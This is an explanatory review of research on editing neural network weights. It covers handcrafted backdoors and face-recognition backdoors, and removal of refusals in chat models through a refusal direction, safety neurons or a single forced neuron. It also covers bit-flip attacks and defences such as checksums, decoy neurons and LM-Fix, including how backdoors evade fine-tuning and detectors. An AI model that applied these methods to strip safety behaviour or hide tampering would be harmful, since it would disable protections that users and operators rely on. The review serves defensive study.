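*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) showed that an attacker can add a backdoor to a trained image classifier without further training. The attacker might be a contractor who trains the network for the victim, or someone who edits a public model. The attacker needs the weights and 50 to 250 sample images.

The attacker picks neurons that can be silenced with little loss of accuracy, so changing their weights does little damage to the network's normal answers. The new weights make each neuron respond strongly to the trigger and weakly to ordinary images, and connect it to the attacker's chosen class. Across four image datasets and four network architectures, the trigger worked at least 96% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most about three percentage points. The edit took between a few minutes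 and an hour.

A victim might try to erase the backdoor by training the network further on clean images. In its simplest form, training changes a weight in proportion to the activation that the weight multiplies:

change in weight = −(learning rate × error signal × activation)

Further training on clean images doesn't change a weight if the activation it multiplies is zero for every image. Hong and colleagues therefore adjusted the biases to bring these activations close to zero. After five passes through a clean dataset, the backdoor's success rate had fallen by at most about 11 percentage points, compared with up to 16 for backdoors planted through training data. They concede that enough further training would always remove the backdoor, but this would essentially mean training the network from scratch.

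They also evaded Neural Cleanse, a detector that tries to reconstruct the trigger. The detector found the backdoor at most 10% of the time when the trigger was larger than 12 by 12 pixels. The test images were 28 by 28 pixels, so a trigger that size covers nearly a fifth of the image, and a person would probably notice it.

Hong and colleagues argue that no tool will ever find every handwritten backdoor, just as no tool can find every malicious function in a compiled program. They suggest that contractors instead supply a cryptographic proof that they trained the network as agreed, though such proofs are not yet practical for large networks. Their argument applies to a victim who has only the altered network, because a victim with a trusted original can compare the two files.

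### A face recognizer that fails on one person

Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, describe a backdoor that needs no added trigger, because it responds to a particular person's face. A face-recognition network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. It reports a match if the angle between two arrows is small enough. The attacker removes one direction from the space in which these arrows lie:

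x′ = x − (r · x) r

Here x is the arrow, r is an arrow of length 1 in the direction to be removed, and r · x is how far x extends in that direction. To make the network fail on one person, the attacker sets r to the average direction of the arrows for that person's photographs.

In a two-dimensional example, Anna's photographs point almost straight up and Ben's point almost directly to the right. The attacker removes the vertical direction:

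| Photograph | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, first | (0.1, 1) | (0.1, 0) |
| Anna, second | (−0.1, 1) | (−0.1, 0) |
| Ben, first | (1, 0.1) | (1, 0) |
| Ben, second | (1, −0.1) | (1, 0) |

The edit removes the part that Anna's photographs had in common and leaves mostly their small differences. The angle between her photographs therefore grows from 11 to 180 degrees, and they no longer match. The angle between Ben's photographs shrinks from 11 degrees to zero.

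In two dimensions, the edit would also make the network confuse many other people with one another, since every arrow ends up on the same line. FaceNet, the network that Zehavi and colleagues used, has 512 dimensions, so 511 remain. For two arrows unrelated to the target, 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them grows by only about 0.2% (a factor of 512/511). What remains of the arrows for the target's photographs points in many different directions, so most pairs of them end up nearly at right angles.

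The attacker can also make two people match by removing the direction that separates them. If Anna's average is (0, 1) and Ben's is (1, 0), removing the direction between those two points moves both to (0.5, 0.5).

Both edits change only the network's last weight matrix and require photographs of the people targeted, but no training. In tests on ten celebrities, the altered network failed to match two photographs of the same celebrity 97–98% of the time, and its accuracy on other people fell by at most 0.1 percentage points. With all ten edits in one network, accuracy fell from 99.35% to 98.87%. Merging two randomly chosen people worked 94.8% of the time on a standard test set, but only 77.5% on a harder set where the system used a stricter threshold.

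An operator who tests the network on ordinary faces would see almost no change. The edit leaves a trace because the last matrix's outputs now span only 511 dimensions, but Zehavi and colleagues describe a variant that restores the missing dimension with information unrelated to the target. Anyone who finds that only the last layer has changed may also mistake the edit for ordinary fine-tuning.

### The direction behind refusals

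Removing a direction from a language model's activations can also stop it from refusing harmful requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. In each, they found one direction along which activations differed between harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction made the models comply with most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

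An attacker can build the removal into the weights, so that the altered model runs on ordinary software. Arditi and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, with and without the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation:

| Model | Success on the original model, with system prompt | After the edit, with system prompt | After the edit, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
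| Llama 2, 7 billion | 0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Someone who edits a model for their own use can leave out the system prompt, so the last column applies to them. An attacker who passes the edited file on doesn't control the prompt, and an operator who kept Llama 2's default system prompt would still have had considerable protection.

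The edit is now known as "abliteration". Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, calls it the standard recipe for popular "uncensored" models, and *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) lists several open-source tools for it. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (November 2026) compared recent models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, with their predecessors and concluded that the newer ones were not uniformly harder to alter.

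Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 11 sets of refusals, including some made on safety grounds and some made because a request was unclear. It found different directions for different kinds of refusal, but adding any of them had a similar effect on how often the model refused. According to *Minionese* (2026), later research also separated the direction for refusing from the one for recognizing harm. A model that has stopped refusing may therefore still recognize that a request is harmful, as PrisonBreak's results also suggested.

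### Safety neurons

A direction usually involves many neurons. Other researchers have looked for safety neurons, the small set of individual neurons that refusals seem to depend on. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) recovered 90% of models' safety performance by intervening on about 5% of their neurons.

Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroStrike*, needed far fewer to remove it. They tested 11 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights from Meta, Google, Alibaba, Microsoft and DeepSeek. They set the activations of selected neurons to zero and sent the models harmful requests without any special wording. Disabling an average of 0.4% of the neurons in the targeted layers raised the attack success rate from 12.1% to 76.9%. (The paper also gives the share of neurons as 1.4% in one place, but its detailed results support 0.4%.)

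The starting figure of 12.1% is high because two DeepSeek models already complied with 39% and 77% of the requests. For the other nine models, the average rose from 2.0% to 75.3%. The effect ranged from 41% for Google's Gemma 2B to 89% for Microsoft's Phi-4.

Many developers adapt an existing model by fine-tuning it, or train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, which is called distillation. Wu and colleagues disabled neurons in such models at the positions they had found in the models they came from:

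| Target models | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 11 original models | 12.1% | 76.9% |
| 11 fine-tuned models | 25.1% | 78.5% |
| 5 distilled models | 41.5% | 84.7% |

The paper's text gives 77.7% for the distilled models, but the five individual results average 84.7%. Fine-tuning and distillation had already weakened refusals considerably, although they were meant to teach subjects such as medicine or mathematics. The remaining refusals still depended on neurons in the same positions as in the base model, so an attacker who has found these neurons in a popular base model can target them in many models derived from it.

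Knowledge of an open model's safety neurons may also help attack closed models. Wu and colleagues used it to train a program that writes misleading prompts, which succeeded 49–56% of the time against three versions of Google's Gemini. Most of this success probably came from other parts of the training, since the neuron information raised the success rate on the open model used for practice only from 65.3% to 73.2%.

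### Forcing a single neuron

Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, reduced the intervention to one neuron. They tested the attack on five Qwen3 models and two Llama 3.1 models, with 1.7 to 70 billion weights, using 100 harmful requests. It succeeded 91.7% of the time on average.

They did not just switch the neuron off. They held its activation at a value opposite in sign to its normal response to harmful requests and between about 3 and 35 times as large. This is a strong disturbance, and it reduced the models' general knowledge. A gentler version first measures how the neuron responds to each prompt and adjusts the forced value accordingly. The table compares both with removing the refusal direction from the same seven models:

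| Intervention | Attack success | Change in general knowledge | Change in school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron, fixed value | 91.7% | −8.8 points | −1.2 points |
| One neuron, adjusted value | 90.4% | −0.6 points | −0.1 points |
| Refusal direction removed | 93.1% | −0.3 points | −0.5 points |

The single-neuron attack is thus no more effective than removing the direction. The adjusted version also needs modified software to measure the neuron before each reply, so an attacker could not deliver it through an altered weight file alone.

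The result is more interesting as evidence about how models refuse. In four Qwen3 models, the neuron already distinguished harmful from harmless requests before safety training, which suggests that this training connected an existing signal to refusals instead of creating a new one. But a large enough change to one neuron can disrupt a process that many neurons carry out together, and in one of the models, changing any one of three neurons was enough to disrupt refusals. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a single neuron is responsible for refusals.

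A defender can use the same neuron as a detector. In Llama 3.1 8B, the neuron's activation identified 95% of harmful requests in a test that included harmless requests worded to seem harmful. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model, identified 83%. The neuron also raised more false alarms, with a precision of 85% compared with 95% for Llama Guard 3.

### What "success" measures and what the model loses

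An attack's success rate is usually the share of replies that are not refusals or that a classifier labels harmful. Neither criterion measures whether the advice in a reply would work. A small model may stop refusing but still lack the knowledge to be of much help.

The measured refusal rate also depends on the choice of judge. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, a search for typical refusal phrases classed 43.3% of about 72,000 replies as refusals, while a second method classed only 35.0% that way. Among the altered models' replies that did not refuse, 66% reached the 512-token limit, so the test could not show whether the models would have completed the task.

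The altered models usually remain useful. Arditi and colleagues tested the largest model in each of five families and found that scores on general knowledge, science questions and mathematics changed by no more than 1.5 points. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, possibly because some of its subjects are close to those that models refuse to discuss. Across 42 altered models in the November 2026 comparison, the average change in capability ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9.

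Disabling whole groups of neurons did more damage. With NeuroStrike, average accuracy on WinoGrande, a common-sense test with two choices per question, fell from 62.9% to 58.8%. Guessing would score 50%, so the models lost about a third of their advantage over chance. On a science test, accuracy fell from 45.2% to 39.9%.

Standard tests can also miss changes in behaviour. Fafuła found that abliterated versions of two models made different decisions from the originals, and that a loss of ability to follow instructions did not explain the differences. The edit made the Gemma model less confident and the Qwen model more confident. An uncensored model installed as an agent may therefore differ from the original in more than its lack of refusals.

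### How much this adds to retraining

Before the refusal direction was found, researchers had shown that anyone with the weights could also remove refusals by fine-tuning the model on examples of harmful replies. Arditi and colleagues therefore argue that their edit does not substantially change the risk of publishing a model's weights.

Editing neurons makes the attack easier. Researchers altered a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 of computing time, without collecting any harmful replies or calculating gradients. The saving matters most to people with little money or expertise. It would hardly matter to an organization capable of stealing a valuable model, because such an organization could easily afford fine-tuning.

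Edits can also be harder to notice than retraining on harmful examples, particularly if they change the model's output only for one person's face or only when a trigger is present. This helps an attacker who passes the altered file on, but only if the recipient has no original to compare it with, since changing even one weight changes the file's checksum. Someone who runs the altered model for themselves has no reason to hide the change.

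For developers, the more important finding is that refusals depend on a small part of the network. A model that refuses nearly every harmful request in testing may lose most of this behaviour after a small edit. Ordinary safety tests cannot detect this weakness because they use only the intact model.

### Training models to refuse without their safety neurons

If refusals depend on too few neurons, developers can try to make them depend on more. SafeNeuron (2026) identifies a model's safety neurons, freezes them and trains the rest of the network on examples of safe and unsafe replies. This is meant to make other neurons contribute to refusals as well.

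Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mask2Shield*, instead switch off the safety neurons while they train the model to refuse harmful requests, so it has to learn to refuse using other neurons. At the same time, they train it, with all its neurons active, to answer harmless requests as the original model did. Training used 600 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, and most runs took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

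Ying and colleagues tested ten defended models by searching each one again for safety neurons and disabling those they found. Without the defence, this attack succeeded on 80 to 279 of 313 harmful requests, depending on the model. With Mask2Shield, it succeeded on 1 to 44. With SafeNeuron, it succeeded on 20 to 270, but the 270 comes from a DeepSeek model that complied with 257 requests even before the attack. Ying and colleagues took the SafeNeuron results from the SafeNeuron paper, so the comparison is not exact.

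Switching off the right neurons during training was essential. In a small Qwen model, the attack succeeded on 2 requests with the full method, but on 209 when an equal number of random neurons were switched off instead. When the training left out harmless requests, the attack never succeeded on this model, but 73 of 100 answers to mathematics problems contained phrases typical of refusals.

The defence also worked against TwinBreak, an attack that selects neurons differently and removes them in five rounds. On one set of harmful requests, TwinBreak succeeded an average of 96% of the time against four undefended models and at most 6% of the time against the defended versions. The defence made some models less capable. Gemma 7B's accuracy in mathematics fell from 33% to 26%, although Qwen2.5 7B's rose from 74% to 79%.

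An attacker could respond by removing more neurons. Ying and colleagues tried this on a defended Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights:

| Neurons removed | Replies judged harmful, out of 313 | Valid replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 100% |
| 2% | 11 | 100% |
| 5% | 18 | 68% |
| 10% | 16 | 0% |

At 10%, the model produced only repetitive nonsense, so the attacker had destroyed it instead of making it comply. The classifier still labeled 16 of these replies harmful, which suggests that some successes in the other rows may also be false.

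Ying and colleagues tested the defence only against the removal of neurons, not against forcing a neuron to an extreme value. They do not claim that it protects against retraining, unrestricted changes to the weights or removal of the refusal direction, which *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) addresses with a separate defence. An attacker who fails to disable refusals by removing neurons could still fine-tune the defended model, and the experiments do not show how much more data or computing time this would take.

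## Detecting and tolerating altered weights

An operator can check a model's weights before loading them, check them again while the model runs, or design the model so that one altered weight does little harm. Checking the file before loading takes little compute and is reliable, but it can't detect a bit that flips later in memory.

### Signed files

Changing even one weight changes a model file's cryptographic hash, so the operator can detect tampering by comparing the file's hash with the one the developer published. But someone who can replace a model file on a website may be able to replace the published hash too. The developer can guard against this by signing the hash with a private key. The operator verifies the signature with the matching public key, hashes the downloaded file and loads it only if the two hashes match.

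Checking the developer's signature catches a handwritten backdoor or a removed refusal direction if someone edited the file after it was signed, but not a backdoor that was already there. A signature from a stranger proves only that the file came from that stranger. The developer's signature also doesn't cover a quantised copy that someone else made, because the copy has a different hash.

The operator could hash the weights in memory before every reply, but at 1 gigabyte per second, a 14-gigabyte model would take 14 seconds.

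### What remote attestation proves

Remote attestation lets a user check what a server has loaded. As the server starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it and records the hashes in protected hardware. The user sends a random number, which prevents the server from reusing an old report. The hardware then signs a report containing that number and the recorded hashes, and the user compares the hashes with the expected ones. The report covers the weights only if the software that loads them also hashes them and adds the result to the record.

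Attestation proves which code and weights the server loaded, but not whether its memory has changed since. If a bit flips an hour later, the record still contains the original hash, so even a new report looks correct. The software would have to hash the weights in memory again to detect the change.

Many confidential virtual machines encrypt their memory in 16-byte blocks, each of which can hold eight 16-bit weights. One flipped bit scrambles the whole block when the processor decrypts it. An attacker can't choose a weight's new value, but scrambling eight weights may still do serious damage.

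### A checksum for each group of weights

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, check the weights each time the processor fetches them from memory. RADAR divides a layer's 8-bit weights into groups, adds up each group and keeps two bits of the sum M:

S₁ = ⌊M / 256⌋ mod 2

S₂ = ⌊M / 128⌋ mod 2

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod 2" gives 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones. RADAR compares the newly computed bits for each group with the correct ones, which are stored in protected memory on the chip.

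Take a group of eight weights: 5, −12, 20, 7, −3, 14, −8 and 9. Their sum is 32, so both bits are 0.

| Change | M | S₁ | S₂ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 5 becomes −123 | −96 | 1 | 1 | Caught |
| 5 becomes −123, 20 becomes −108 | −224 | 1 | 0 | Caught |
| 5 becomes −123, −12 becomes 116 | 32 | 0 | 0 | Missed |
| 5 becomes 69 | 96 | 0 | 0 | Missed |

The first three changes flip top bits, each worth 128. In the third, one flip subtracts 128 and the other adds it back, so the sum stays the same. The last change flips the next bit down, which is worth only 64.

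RADAR makes cancelling pairs hard to plan by using a secret key to choose which weights enter the sum with their signs reversed. If the key reverses −12 but not 5, the two changes in the missed pair add up instead of cancelling, and RADAR catches them. RADAR also builds each group from weights that are far apart in the layer, at a secret spacing, so the attacker doesn't know which weights share a group.

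When the researchers made ten chosen bit flips in ResNet-18, RADAR caught 9.6 of them on average. One caught flip is enough to reveal an attack, so RADAR rarely misses an attack. In a simulation with ten random top-bit flips in a layer of 512 weights, checked in groups of 32, it missed about one attack in 100,000.

RADAR then sets every weight in the damaged group to zero, which does little harm because most weights are small. This raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 0.18% to between 61% and 66%, depending on the group size, compared with 69.8% before the attack. (The abstract says "above 69%", which these results don't support.)

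In a simulated processor, RADAR added 1.8% to ResNet-18's running time, and its stored bits took 5.6 kilobytes. For the smaller ResNet-20, it added 5.3%, and the bits took 8.2 kilobytes. A standard error-detecting code added almost 10% to ResNet-18's running time and needed 36 kilobytes. RADAR's bits would take about 3.4 megabytes for a language model with 7 billion 8-bit weights in groups of 512, but Li and colleagues tested only the two image classifiers.

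They also considered an attacker who knew about the checksum but not the key or the spacing, and who made ten extra flips to cancel the first ten's effect on the checksum. Detection fell sharply when each group contained neighbouring weights, but stayed near its usual level when the groups used the secret spacing. An attacker who avoided top bits needed about 30 flips instead of ten to do similar damage to ResNet-20, and a third checksum bit caught those flips as well.

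### Hashing only the most sensitive layers

Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, compute an 8-bit hash for a whole layer, one weight at a time:

hⱼ = T(hⱼ₋₁ ⊕ xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the next weight, and ⊕ (exclusive or) compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. T is a table of the numbers from 0 to 255 in random order. Different inputs to T always give different outputs, so changing one weight always changes the final hash. If several weights change, there is a 1 in 256 chance that a later change undoes the effect of an earlier one.

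To save time, HashTag hashes only the layers where changing a weight's sign is likely to raise the loss most. By checking one to five layers, it detected all 50 attacks on each of six image classifiers, with no false alarms. It added less than 1% to the running time and needed at most 1.3 kilobytes. With only 50 attacks for each classifier, the true miss rate could still be up to about 6%.

The attacker in this study knows which layers HashTag checks, but not the secret order in which it reads the weights. Javaheripi and Koushanfar tested only the ordinary gradient search, which is not designed to avoid the checked layers. *NeuroPots* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2023) found that the flips chosen by this search depend heavily on the attacker's sample images. In three runs on ResNet-20, no layer received a flip every time. An attacker who avoids the checked layers might need more flips, but HashTag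 would not detect them.

### Decoy neurons

NeuroPots tries to steer an attacker's bit flips toward a few weights that the defender monitors. The gradient for a weight is an error signal multiplied by the weight's input activation. If the defender doubles a neuron's activation, the gradients for its outgoing weights also roughly double, so an attacker's gradient-based search is more likely to choose them. The defender checks these weights often and keeps a clean copy to restore them.

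In one attack on a VGG-16 network, 10 of the 13 bit flips hit decoy weights. Restoring those weights raised accuracy from 10.7% to 90.3%, although the other three flips remained. The attacker's search chooses each flip to add to the damage from earlier ones, so the later flips did little harm once the defender had undone the first few.

NeuroPots detected every attack in tests on five image classifiers and a speech-command classifier. It restored accuracy to within three percentage points of the original after 78–98% of ordinary attacks and 64–90% of attacks by people who knew how the decoys worked but not where they were. The decoys lowered normal accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 points when the defender added them without retraining, and the checks added 1–10% to the running time.

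An attacker who knows where the decoys are can avoid them. In response, Liu and colleagues added more decoys and halved the activations of other sensitive neurons. This raised the number of bit flips needed to break ResNet-20 from 14 to as many as 243, but the attacker could still escape detection.

### Protecting the check itself

A checksum is useless if the attacker can disable the code that compares it. In *BITSHIELD*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) took 13 neural networks compiled into stand-alone programs and flipped every bit of their code, one at a time. On average, flipping any one of 2.9% of the bits reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing. Most of these flips made the network give nearly every image the same label.

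In one example, a bit flip turned part of an instruction into a command to leave the function. The program would then skip the rest of the function, including any checksum comparison there. Quantising the weights doesn't solve this problem, because the vulnerable bits are in the code. *GPUBreach* later exploited a similar weakness by altering a branch in NVIDIA's mathematics library.

BitShield uses the code's checksum as a key instead of only comparing it with a stored value. When the program is compiled, BitShield combines certain numbers with the correct checksum using exclusive or. At run time, it computes the checksum again and uses it to recover them:

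recovered number = original number ⊕ correct checksum ⊕ current checksum

If the code is intact, the two checksums cancel, leaving the original number. Suppose the number is 20 (00010100) and the correct checksum is 01100011, but a flip has changed the current checksum to 11010010. The recovered number is then 10100101, or −91.

BitShield needs these numbers for a second test, which looks for unusual decisions. It computes how strongly the last layer's weights would have to change to push the network's answer towards a random guess, and raises an alarm if the result is outside the range found on training data. Altered code usually spoils this calculation, so an attacker can't simply skip the checksum. An unusual but legitimate input can also fall outside the range, so Chen and colleagues widen it somewhat. A third test compares checksums before each layer and stops the program early if they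 differ, unless the attacker has disabled it.

BitShield detected an average of 97.5% of attacks by people who knew its full design, and slowed the program by 2.5%. It was designed for classifiers and does not protect temporary results, because each new input overwrites them. That reasoning doesn't apply to a language model's shared prompt cache, where a damaged block can affect many later requests.

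All these methods also need a safe place to store their secrets. RADAR assumes that the attacker cannot corrupt the core of the operating system. An attacker who gains administrator control, as in *GPUBreach*, could replace the weights, the stored checksums and the program that compares them.

### Limiting the damage from one flip

Other defences allow bit flips but limit their effect. Quantisation keeps every altered weight within its layer's range. The loss of accuracy can be small; Javaheripi and Koushanfar found low-precision versions of two image classifiers that stayed within 1–2% of the floating-point accuracy. However, an attacker can still ruin an 8-bit network with about ten well-chosen flips.

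Binary weights go further by allowing only two values. If these are −0.1 and 0.1, every flip changes a weight by exactly 0.2. *Aegis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that ruining such a network takes about 40 to 300 times as many flips. However, the developer has to train it from scratch, and in the paper's tests it was 1.3 to 11.2 percentage points less accurate than the original. It was also easier to backdoor. The TBT method needed about 50 flips, compared with 206 in the original, for a similar success rate.

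Capping activations stops a damaged neuron from overwhelming the next layer. In the earlier exponent-flip example, a cap of 6 would reduce the neuron's contributions to the next layer from 131 and −66 to 0.6 and −0.3. The cap requires one comparison per activation and can reduce accuracy if normal activations exceed it.

Limiting the weights themselves works similarly, but PrisonBreak largely overcame such a limit once it searched for bit flips that stayed within it.

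Weight reconstruction spreads a change in one weight over several. A change of −0.256 in one weight might become −0.032 in each of eight, so no single input has as large an effect. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that weight reconstruction and modified activation functions protect less well than binary weights. Javaheripi and Koushanfar note that weight reconstruction lowers the network's accuracy.

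### Random exits

Aegis protects image classifiers against bit flips that produce an answer the attacker chose. It adds early exits to the network and selects a few of them at random for each image. An attacker who alters only the last layer doesn't affect images classified at an earlier exit, and one who targets several exits can't predict which ones the network will use. Aegis also trains the classifiers at these exits on simulated bit flips.

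The researchers tested two small networks on four image collections and allowed 50 flips per attack. The TBT backdoor worked 64–100% of the time without a defence and 10–36% with Aegis. They also designed three attacks that targeted the added exits as well, which succeeded 10–61% of the time, depending on the attack and the network. With 500 flips, even an attack that ignored the added exits reached 58% on one network.

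Aegis reduced ordinary accuracy by 0.3 to 2 percentage points. It added about 7 megabytes to a 58-megabyte network but more than tripled the size of a 1.9-megabyte one. Many images exited the network early, so the average running time fell to 46–59% of the original. However, early exits can reveal an image's class through the response time. Choosing exits at random may weaken that leak, but Wang and colleagues did not measure it.

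### Checks for large language models

RADAR, HashTag and Aegis were tested only on image classifiers, most of them small. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) checks language models with 1 to 30 billion weights. The server runs a fixed test prompt through the model, generates one token and compares the last layer's output with a stored copy. A damaged weight usually changes this output, because its effect passes through all the later layers. The server can run the test after generating each reply and release it only if the test output matches the stored copy exactly.

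They tested ten versions of nine models, with 500,000 random single-bit flips in each:

| Length of the test prompt | Flips detected | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8–48% | 0.3–0.7% |
| 10 tokens | 66–97% | 0.5–0.9% |
| 200 tokens | 91.1–99.8% | 1.0–7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 96.8–99.9% | 3.5–28.9% |

The paper's summary gives a detection rate of more than 94%, but with the 200-token prompt the rate was below 94% for five of the ten versions. Most of the missed flips were in the least significant bits and had no meaningful effect on perplexity.

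LM-Fix can also repair the model. It finds the damaged layer by comparing each layer's output with a stored copy, then identifies the affected rows and columns of the weight matrix. The server keeps the results of some calculations on the original weights and solves linear equations to recover the lost values. This requires 1.9–5% more memory. It can restore up to 50 weights per layer and is more than 100 times faster than reloading the whole model.

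On the 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2, LM-Fix detected and repaired all the tested variants of PrisonBreak and a similar attack, which used 5 to 25 bit flips. But Tahmasivand and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew the test prompt and looked for flips that left the model's output for it unchanged. They also did not test any mixture-of-experts models, where a flip in an expert that the test prompt never uses would go undetected.

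The exact comparison could also cause false alarms, and the paper doesn't report how often this happened. Yamamoto and Matsuura found that a graphics processor can produce slightly different numbers when it repeats a calculation, even without a fault. A service that streams its replies would have another problem, because the user would see most of the text before the test finished.

*BitFlipScope* (2025) presents a method for locating and repairing flips in language models. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) proposes a defence that needs no retraining and is meant to limit the harm from both random and chosen flips without adding much delay or storage. Protecting only the most critical bits seems less promising, because it barely weakened Flip-Agent when Wang and colleagues tried it.

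### Coverage of the defences

The entries for signed files and attestation are based on how those methods work, and the other entries are test results. "Temporary data" includes activations and cached prompt data.

| Defence | Altered file | Random fault in memory | Chosen flips in memory | Altered temporary data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed file | Caught if altered after signing | Missed | Missed | Missed |
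| Remote attestation | Caught if the record includes the weights | Missed after loading | Missed after loading | Missed |
| RADAR | Untested | About 1 in 100,000 sets of ten top-bit flips missed | About 96% of flips caught in ResNet-18 | Untested |
| HashTag | Untested | Untested on whole networks | All attacks caught, but none avoided the checked layers | Untested |
| NeuroPots | Untested | Untested | All attacks caught unless the attacker knows where the decoys are | Untested |
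| BitShield | Untested | Untested | 97.5% of attacks caught | Untested |
| Binary weights | Untested | Untested | Harder to ruin the network, sometimes easier to plant a backdoor | Untested |
| Limits on weights | Untested | Untested | PrisonBreak succeeds 70.2% of the time after adapting | Untested |
| Aegis | Untested | Untested | Adapted attacks succeed 10–61% of the time with 50 flips | Untested |
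| LM-Fix, 200-token test | Untested | 91.1–99.8% of single flips caught | All variants of two attacks caught on one model | Untested |
| Hashes of cached prompt data | Missed | Missed in weights | Missed in weights | All 120 simulated flips caught |
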